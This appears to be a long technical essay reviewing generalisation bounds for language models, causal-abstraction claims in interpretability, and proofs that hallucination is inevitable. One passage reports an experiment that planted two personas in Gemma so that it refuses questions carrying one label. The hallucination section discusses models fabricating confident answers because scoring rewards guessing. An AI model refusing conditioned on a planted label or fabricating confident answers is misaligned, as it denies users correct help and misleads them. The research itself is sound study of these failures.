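$$\mathbb E_{Q}R(h)\le\mathbb E_{Q}\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 bits in the earlier example make no difference to the error. If we fill them in at random, only the other 80,000 add to the KL term, and the penalty falls from 0.19 to 0.17.

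### From images to language models

Language models raise two further problems. First, their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Theorists therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of random guessing. If $\alpha$ is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits. Second, the tokens of a text are not independent.

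*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoided the second problem by treating a whole document, or a chunk of 1,024 tokens, as one example. This leaves few examples, so the bound is useful only for extremely compressed models. For chunks, a heavily compressed GPT-2, which wrote ungrammatical text, had a guaranteed loss of at most 12.09 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. The bound for the original model was 65.37.

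In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted every token as an example by using a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. This gave them 9 billion examples for GPT-2 and 1.2 trillion for LLaMA2, so they could use publicly available models and store each parameter in fewer bits.

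| Model | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

A loss of 4.28 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, compared with 1 in 32,000 for random guessing. Within each family, bigger models predict text better but have worse guarantees, because the square root in the formula grows with model size. At two bits per parameter, it is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and 0.20 for the largest LLaMA2, and this increase outweighs the improvement in prediction.

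Counting tokens also changed what the bound is about. It covers

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big],$$

the expected loss when we keep the beginning of each training text and draw a new next token. If the training data contains "She poured the milk into the jug", the bound concerns the other words that might have followed "She poured the milk into the". It doesn't extend to a sentence about a plumber that begins in a way the model has never seen. The informal claim was about new texts, and the theorem is about new continuations of old ones.

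Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the quantity is still meaningful, since many different tokens could follow most beginnings. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is for the quantity itself, not the bound on it. As model size increased, the quantity improved while the bounds in the table got worse.

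### Tighter bounds, with and without scale

Finzi and colleagues bounded the same quantity with a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Let $\mathcal C$ be the compressed model's size in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. The main penalty is proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, which is a large improvement when $\mathcal C$ is small. For example, when $\mathcal C$ is 0.01, $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ is 0.1, ten times as large.

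In their worked example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The gap is then at most

$$\underbrace{1.2}_{\mathcal C\ln V}+\underbrace{0.03}_{\text{variation}}+\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{smoothing}}+\underbrace{0.1}_{\text{rounding}}\approx1.8\text{ nats per token.}$$

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing. This means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 14% in training, and the theorem guarantees at least about 2% on test data. The bound is far from vacuous, but it allows a gap many times larger than the one engineers see.

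Finzi and colleagues claim in their title that larger models provably generalise better. On Pythia models with a fixed four bits per parameter, the total bound improved with size, but its two largest penalties stayed the same. For the gap to keep shrinking, the model's compressed size has to grow more slowly than the training data. They argue that it does, because a network starts as a short program plus a random seed, and everything else in it must come from the text. They estimate how much information the network takes from the text by using the training curve to add up how much worse the model predicted each token during training than it does at the end. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, while the data grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

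A model needs more than 20 to 30 billion parameters before this estimate gives a smaller file than counting parameters does, and Finzi and colleagues tested none that large. The estimate also takes the shape of the training curve as given, so "provably" applies to the step from the curve to the bound. They acknowledge that they haven't explained why the curve has that shape.

The tightest recent bounds are for a later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of parameters, using Qwen3.5-4B. The model's answers are partly random, so they treated the random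 numbers as part of the data, which makes each answer a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model.

Their bound penalised only the size of the change that training made to the model. They first trained a "teacher" without tight limits on size, then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy, but still higher than the original Qwen model's accuracy. On the 456,285 mathematics questions, the size penalty was 7 or 8 percentage points, so by the formula the entire change fits into about a kilobyte.

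The proof can leave out the other four billion parameters only if the sampled questions did not influence the original model. Most of these datasets were public before Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026, so its training text may have included some of the questions. If it did, the proof doesn't apply as it stands.

### Do the bounds explain deep learning?

Wilson thinks they largely do, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues this partly by showing that much simpler models behave in the same supposedly mysterious way. One is a curve built from powers of $x$ up to $x^{150}$, with a penalty on the coefficients that doubles with each power. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on $x$ and 1,024 on $x^{10}$. The curve stays simple when the data are simple, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian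 process, a standard statistical method, fits CIFAR-10 images with partly random labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well.

On this account, such models share a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent almost anything but tend towards simple solutions among those that fit. The countable hypothesis bound describes this situation well because it penalises a complicated solution only if training chooses it. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that a good measure of generalisation must give different values for real and random labels, and the bound also meets this requirement.

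The results for language models partly support him. Lotfi and colleagues checked whether their bounds reflected anything beyond word frequencies by comparing GPT-2 with Markov chains, which use a table to predict each token from the last few. With one previous token, the Markov chain had a better bound (10.5 bits) than GPT-2 (11.1). With four, its bound rose to 22.4 bits because its table had grown so large, while GPT-2's was 7.9, so GPT-2 had learned a more compact way to use longer contexts. In another experiment, as networks' parameters were stored in fewer bits, the networks lost the ability to recall random number sequences much sooner than sequences with a pattern.

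One objection is that the theorems are about altered models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the LLaMA2 result applies to a two-bit version of the model and may not hold for the original. Wilson replies that compressed models often perform nearly as well as the originals. This answers the objection well for the mildly compressed models people use, but poorly for the compressed GPT-2, which could no longer write a grammatical sentence.

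Bazinet and colleagues get round the problem by finding a simpler model with a good guarantee on its error rate and measuring how often it disagrees with the original on new, unlabelled data. If the simpler model is wrong at most 10% of the time and the two disagree on at most 3% of cases, the original is wrong at most 13% of the time. They tested this on image classifiers and on language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative.

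The other objection is that anyone who only wants a guarantee can get a better one by testing the finished model on new data. The model is fixed before the data arrive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without any list of alternative models. With a million new examples, the penalty is 0.0012 instead of 0.19. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, concede this for their own bound, which depends on how many features a model's internal vectors use. They prefer theirs because the simple bound gives "no structural insight". But they also keep the model fixed and measure its loss on held-out text. A model that had merely memorised its training text would have a high loss there, which would reveal the memorisation however many features the model used.

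Compression bounds show that having billions of parameters doesn't prevent a network from generalising. If a network fits a large sample and has a short description, it will almost certainly do well on more data of the same kind. The bounds don't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Wilson calls the stronger preference of larger models for simple solutions "a fascinating open question". He suggests that such solutions take up more of the space of possible parameters, and cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until some fitted the data, and these also generalised competitively. If this is right for language models as well, it would explain why training finds such networks, though the bound is valid whatever the reason.

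### Equal loss, different behaviour

If someone proved that a language model's gap was zero, we would know its average next-token loss on text like its training text, but little about the other abilities that people call generalisation. For example, a person who wants questions answered would choose a chat version of LLaMA2 over a plain one, even though Lotfi and colleagues found worse guarantees for the chat versions and concluded that training for dialogue harms generalisation on next-token prediction.

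Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues make the general argument in *Position* (2024). They trained a small transformer on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. When given beginnings that already broke the second rule, such as abaa, the model still completed the strings with equal numbers of each letter 43.7% of the time.

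Such beginnings never occur in the training distribution, so how the model completes them does not affect the loss. To demonstrate this, Reizinger and colleagues trained two more models, adding an objective that rewarded right completions of the broken strings in one and wrong completions in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. A theorem about the loss therefore cannot distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

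Real text is more varied, and a language model gives almost every string some probability, but rare cases still barely affect the average loss. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a few-shot prompt, and that a model gives these answers a probability of 1 in 1,000 where a better model is nearly certain. Each answer adds about 10 bits of loss, which raises the average by 0.00001 bits per token. Reizinger and colleagues proved a version of this for the setting in which Xie and colleagues had derived in-context learning from Bayesian inference. They showed that a model can have a loss arbitrarily close to that of the ideal model and still give wrong answers to sufficiently long few-shot prompts.

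These are proofs that such models exist, and ordinary training may rarely produce them. Among language models trained in similar ways, though, lower loss usually goes with better performance on other tasks. This is an empirical finding about training, and it could fail for a new training method without contradicting any bound on the gap.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which generalisation fails completely. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions, and first trained Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and "Bob" does the reverse.

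They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on new questions with this label rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical, so the model still had the knowledge it needed, but training had made it answer as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. A generalisation bound for questions labelled A could be correct and tight for this model, because it covers only that distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that their own guarantees likewise stop holding when the questions in use differ from those in training, unless someone has labelled data of the new kind.

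Barzdukas and colleagues planted the two characters and don't expect natural failures to look so neat. But the pattern also appeared in models from other families and in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In another experiment, they labelled the questions with years. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model on that year but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't improve it on 2027. Retraining such a model every year would therefore always leave it underperforming on the next year's questions.

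## Saying that a network implements an algorithm

A bound on the generalisation gap concerns how often a network is right, but researchers who study the inside of networks make claims about the method a network uses to solve a task. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as months.

To implement an algorithm, a network must do more than give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network. Checking this requires deciding which part of the network corresponds to which step. The standard formalisation, causal abstraction, restricts this choice so little that the definition can become vacuous.

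### One interchange intervention

Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must answer yes if the symbols are equal in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the symbols in the first pair are equal (call the result $B_1$), does the same for the second pair ($B_2$), and then checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that does this for inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer is

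$$h=\big(\max(0,x_1-x_2),\ \max(0,x_2-x_1),\ \max(0,x_3-x_4),\ \max(0,x_4-x_3)\big).$$

The first two numbers are both zero exactly when the first pair is equal, and the last two do the same for the second pair. With $a=h_1+h_2$ and $b=h_3+h_4$, the rest of the network computes

$$y=\max\big(0,\ |a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\big),$$

where $y=0$ means yes.

An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's run, and lets that run finish. Here we copy the two numbers that correspond to $B_1$.

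| Run | Input | Hidden layer | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

We then do the same to the algorithm. It takes $B_1$ from the source (equal) and $B_2$ from the base (equal), and answers yes. If the network also answers yes, it cannot simply have copied the source's answer, since both ordinary runs gave no. If the network and the algorithm agree in this way for all pairs of inputs and all the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

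### The alignment map

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. In general, an alignment map $\phi$ is a one-to-one function that translates a layer's state $h$ into a new list of numbers, with some of these numbers assigned to each variable. An interchange then happens in the new coordinates:

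$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h^{\text{source}})_{\text{variable}},\ \phi(h^{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Researchers usually find $\phi$ by distributed alignment search. They leave the network unchanged and train $\phi$ until the network's answers after interchanges match the algorithm's. They then test $\phi$ on new pairs of inputs, and the share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

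A flexible map can compute part of the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that stores two bits, $d_1$, which records whether the first pair is equal, and $d_2$, which is the final answer. The circuit computes $d_2$ directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output, ignoring $d_1$. We can map these bits to $b_1$ and $b_2$ by setting $b_1=d_1$ and setting $b_2$ to 1 if $d_1=d_2$ and 0 otherwise. Then $b_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal, as $B_2$ should be.

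For the base and source in the table, the circuit stores (0, 0) and (1, 0), which translate to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Copying $b_1$ from the source gives (1, 1), which translates back to $d_1=d_2=1$, so the circuit answers yes. It passes the test, but the comparison of $b_1$ with $b_2$ happened in the translation back, not in the circuit.

### Any algorithm, if the map is free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen. With no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

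- There are countably many possible inputs, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to assign a neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

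The proof builds the map layer by layer. There are more real numbers than inputs, so in each coordinate $\phi$ can assign a different number to every state that occurs. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can read the value of any variable from it.

An interchange combines coordinates from different inputs, usually into a list that no single input produces, so we are free to choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends that list. We compute the algorithm's output for each such list and assign the list an unused state that makes the network produce the same output, so the finished map is an enormous lookup table containing the algorithm's outputs. The third condition guarantees that a suitable state exists, and states very close to it lead to the same output, so there are enough for every combination to have its own.

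Sutter and colleagues summarise the theorem as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", which is slightly too strong because of the last condition. An interchange changes nothing when the source and the base are the same input, so a network that gets this input wrong will disagree with the algorithm. No language model gets every input right, but researchers can limit their claim to the inputs that the model does get right.

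The other conditions are mostly reasonable. There are countably many texts, and large networks have plenty of neurons. Some models can never make certain tokens the most probable, which violates the third condition, but this seems rare in practice. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different states. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same state.

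The proof assumes exact arithmetic. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so one coordinate of a real network cannot identify every possible text. Several coordinates together could still identify every text in a realistic dataset, so the assumption is more a gap in the proof than a reason to trust unrestricted maps.

### What training finds

A map may exist but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with the task of comparing two pairs, using small networks with three hidden layers that solved it more than 99% of the time. Linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. Non-linear maps, which were themselves reversible neural networks, matched it almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy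 even when the network being studied had random weights.

In another experiment, they knew which algorithm each network had learned. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each state that two inputs are equal. An equivalent algorithm computes "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm and another to store those of the second. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored nearly perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly, so the scores no longer showed which one a network had learned.

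They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA to pick the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but with a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start of training.

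Two results show the limits of what the maps learned. First, for the two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first symbol forward and does all the comparing in the last step. The theorem covers this algorithm too, but no map scored much above 50%, roughly chance. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples, but not 1.28 million. Second, when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, the trained language model still matched the algorithm, but the random one no longer did.

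### The same problem for rocks and walls

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that on a naive account of computation, practically any physical object implements any program. Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A. A rock warming in the sun passes through three physical states in the same period. If we label the first and third "A" and the second "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order.

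One reply is that the rock did this only once, so we cannot infer what it would have done with another input. David Chalmers therefore required the system to have separate parts corresponding to parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by using interchange interventions to test what would happen if one part had a different value. Geiger and colleagues describe the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument because it applies despite these causal requirements. The alignment map, like the labels on the rock, can supply the structure that the system was supposed to have.

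### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious fix is to restrict the map. Most researchers use linear maps, often only rotations. They therefore rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions, or in planes and other flat subspaces, of the space of their internal vectors.

This restriction excludes the two-bit circuit. With a linear map, the change an interchange makes to the base state depends only on the difference between the source and base states. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the stored answer $d_2$ has to rise from 0 to 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), it has to fall from 1 to 0. The difference is (1, 0) in both cases, so a linear map would add the same amount each time and could not produce both changes.

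The restriction to linear maps has some support besides the fact that it blocks the theorem. Information along a direction is easy for the network to use because a later layer can read it with a single matrix multiplication. Geiger and colleagues also list successful work with linear maps on arithmetic, syntax and factual recall. In the experiments with the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively supported the hypothesis but could not justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

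The evidence on whether networks store information this way is mixed. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence used a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Two symbols can then lie on the same line, and no linear map separates them. For a transformer trained on the board game Othello, one team reported a non-linear representation of the board, but later work found a linear one.

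Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as evidence against linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but multi-dimensional. They disagree partly about what "linear" means. No single direction gives each day its place on the circle, but a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly. This supports trying linear maps first, although researchers who search only with linear maps would be unlikely to find such a case.

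### Linear maps that mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a layer contains two numbers, $g$ and $s$. The number $g$ is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, but later layers ignore it. The number $s$ makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so $s$ is always −1.

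We can also use $g$ and $s-g$ as the coordinates. "The man next to the counter" is then (−1, 0), and the same phrase with "woman" is (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which means $g=1$ and $s=1$, and the model continues with "are". The opposite swap gives $s=-3$, and the verb stays singular. The model appears to use a plural verb for women only because recovering $s$ requires adding $g$ to the second coordinate.

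They call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can connect the two whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. A rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

The experiments produced the gender effect in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, then tested a more plausible hypothesis: that Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64 by computing a carry from 7 + 4 and adding it to the tens. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates found one.

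But removing those two dimensions from the layer lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The same method could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop isn't conclusive, but together these results are good evidence that the model doesn't use this feature to add. It may still compute a carry somewhere else or store it non-linearly.

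A feature counts as a parasite only if its two directions are causally independent in the network, a condition that Sutter and colleagues define only informally. Gender and verb number are easy to judge, but judging a carry, which does matter in addition, requires further experiments like these.

### Implementation without explanation

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the alignment map is complicated, because we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between implementing and explaining when it notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

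In their view, a good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, we can expect the child to compare pairs of arrows as well. A lookup table built for shapes and faces would not support that prediction. The right restriction on maps may therefore differ between brains and artificial networks, or between tasks, depending on which maps support predictions.

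This is a large concession, because among researchers "the network implements this algorithm" usually means that the algorithm explains how the network gets its answers, and on their account the phrase no longer implies this. It would be clearer to reserve "implements" for the stronger claim, or at least to name the permitted maps whenever using it. Geiger and colleagues also understate the theorem's practical relevance when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. This was true of the algorithm that copies the first symbol, but training found maps for most of the others, including on language models with random weights.

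Their emphasis on new situations is still the most useful part of the reply. The experiment with unfamiliar names supports it, because that test distinguished the trained model from the random one and the ordinary test did not. But success on new inputs is not sufficient either. The spurious carry worked on sums kept out of the map's training data, and the researchers had to remove the two dimensions to show that the model could add almost as well without them.

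## Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A language model can work out that 27 and 64 make 91, but it can know a stranger's birthday only if it has learned the date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

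Users usually use "hallucination" to mean a confident false statement from a model that could have said "I don't know". Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools may be hallucinating less, but that users still miss false answers given in confident language. Several papers prove that hallucination is unavoidable, each under its own definition. A model can always say "I don't know", so what each proof shows depends largely on whether its definition counts that answer as a hallucination.

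### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a trained model as a computable function, a program that takes any string and always returns a string. The truth is another computable function $f$, and $f(s)$ is the only correct output for the input $s$. Training shows the model examples of $f$, and $h^{[i]}$ is the model after $i$ examples. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

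$$\text{for every } i \text{ there is an } s \text{ with } h^{[i]}(s)\neq f(s),$$

which means that at every stage of training it gets at least one input wrong.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three questions, and every answer is a number. We write the models' answers in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each question, and add one to each number on the diagonal. We define the results as the correct answers to the three questions.

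| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 10 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 10 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **9** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. The full proof does the same with an infinite list that contains every model of some kind at every stage of training. One such list covers all polynomial-time programs, which Xu and colleagues say include all existing language models. The construction isn't circular, because a model trained on $j$ examples has at least $j$ others before it in the list, so the answers it trained on are already fixed when the construction reaches it.

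A second theorem shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. Its proof defines the true answer to the nth question to differ from the answers of the first n models in the list, so the nth model is wrong on the nth question and every later one.

Therefore, no training method can learn every computable truth perfectly from examples. This limit is real but very general. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* points out that a pocket calculator also hallucinates under this definition.

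The proof shows that for any given list of models, we can choose a set of "true" answers that makes each model wrong on at least one question. The truth in the table was made up this way, after the models had answered. If question 1 is "What is 2 + 2?", model A answered correctly, but the construction counts its answer as wrong. Users care about what is true in our world, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a model is wrong about that.

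Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This conclusion drifts to another quantifier, except for questions that need more computation than a model can do. One of their examples is listing every string of $n$ symbols from a two-letter alphabet. There are $2^n$ such strings, so no polynomial-time model can complete the list for every $n$. But reciting a birthday takes hardly any computation, and they state that their work "does not account for hallucinations on problems within LLMs' computational capabilities".

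They also exempt models that use search engines, databases or other outside knowledge. "Theorem 3 is inapplicable herein", they write, because such a system learns about the truth from something other than training examples. Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed database is still a computable function, so it would also hallucinate under some other ground truth. But if the database contains Kalai's birthday, the model gets that birthday right.

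The paper is inconsistent about abstention. Under its definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it is a string other than $f(s)$. But in the discussion, Xu and colleagues write: "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." That remark matches ordinary usage but requires a different definition of hallucination from the one in the theorem.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

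*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single correct answer with a set of acceptable ones. It then proves a stronger negative result, that there is a single ground truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often.

This truth must be strange enough that "I don't know" is an unacceptable answer to infinitely many questions, because a program that always prints "I don't know" is also a model. There must also be no program that can pick an acceptable answer to every question, since that program would be a model that never hallucinates.

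Their main point is that an infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question $n$ with probability $1/2^n$. A model that gets every question wrong from the 21st onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user meets one only about once in a million questions:

$$\sum_{n=21}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}=\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx 0.000001 .$$

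Suzuki and colleagues prove that the right training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like, whatever the truth is. The result requires training data that is good and plentiful enough, and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, we should attribute them to the data or the algorithm, not to computability.

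That conclusion seems right, but the positive theorem is also less useful than it sounds. It assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so the learner can't infer an unseen answer from the ones it has seen. To guarantee a low error rate, the training data must cover nearly everything people are likely to ask. For a question about an obscure person's birthday, the date has to be in the data.

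Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many and a large enough training set could contain them all. The limit on length rules out infinitely many errors, but it makes little practical difference, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ inputs of 100 tokens.

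### Why a model guesses a birthday

Kalai and colleagues divide plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. For a question about someone's birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 dates are errors.

They first consider base models, which have only learned to predict text. Suppose the training text always answers such questions with a date but never mentions this person. The best prediction then gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. A model that generates text from this prediction names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, even though it has learned exactly what it should from the text.

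The general theorem compares generating statements with judging them. We can use any language model as a judge by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors. We then test the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If it is wrong with probability $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$, the model's own error rate satisfies

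$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta ,$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid responses. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution.

In the birthday example, every date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects everything and is wrong half the time, and $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1-2/364\approx0.995$, close to the true rate of 0.997.

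For a whole collection of unrelated facts, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next question concerns a fact the training data never mentioned. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, the theorem for birthdays guarantees, with 99% probability, an error rate of at least

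$$0.20-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta\approx0.18-\delta ,\qquad N=10^8 .$$

With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the bound is vacuous.

Unlike the diagonal argument, this account predicts which questions lead to hallucination, and the evidence is consistent with it. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data, and reports that models treat invented concepts much like rare ones.

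The bound allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining if its $\delta$ is large. If the training text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" otherwise, a model that always abstains has a $\delta$ of 0.9, and its error rate can be zero. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model could otherwise lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities, but later training may raise it again. Kalai and colleagues therefore head one passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

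Real chatbots go through further training after pretraining and still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a random guess at a birthday would lose about 9 points on average.

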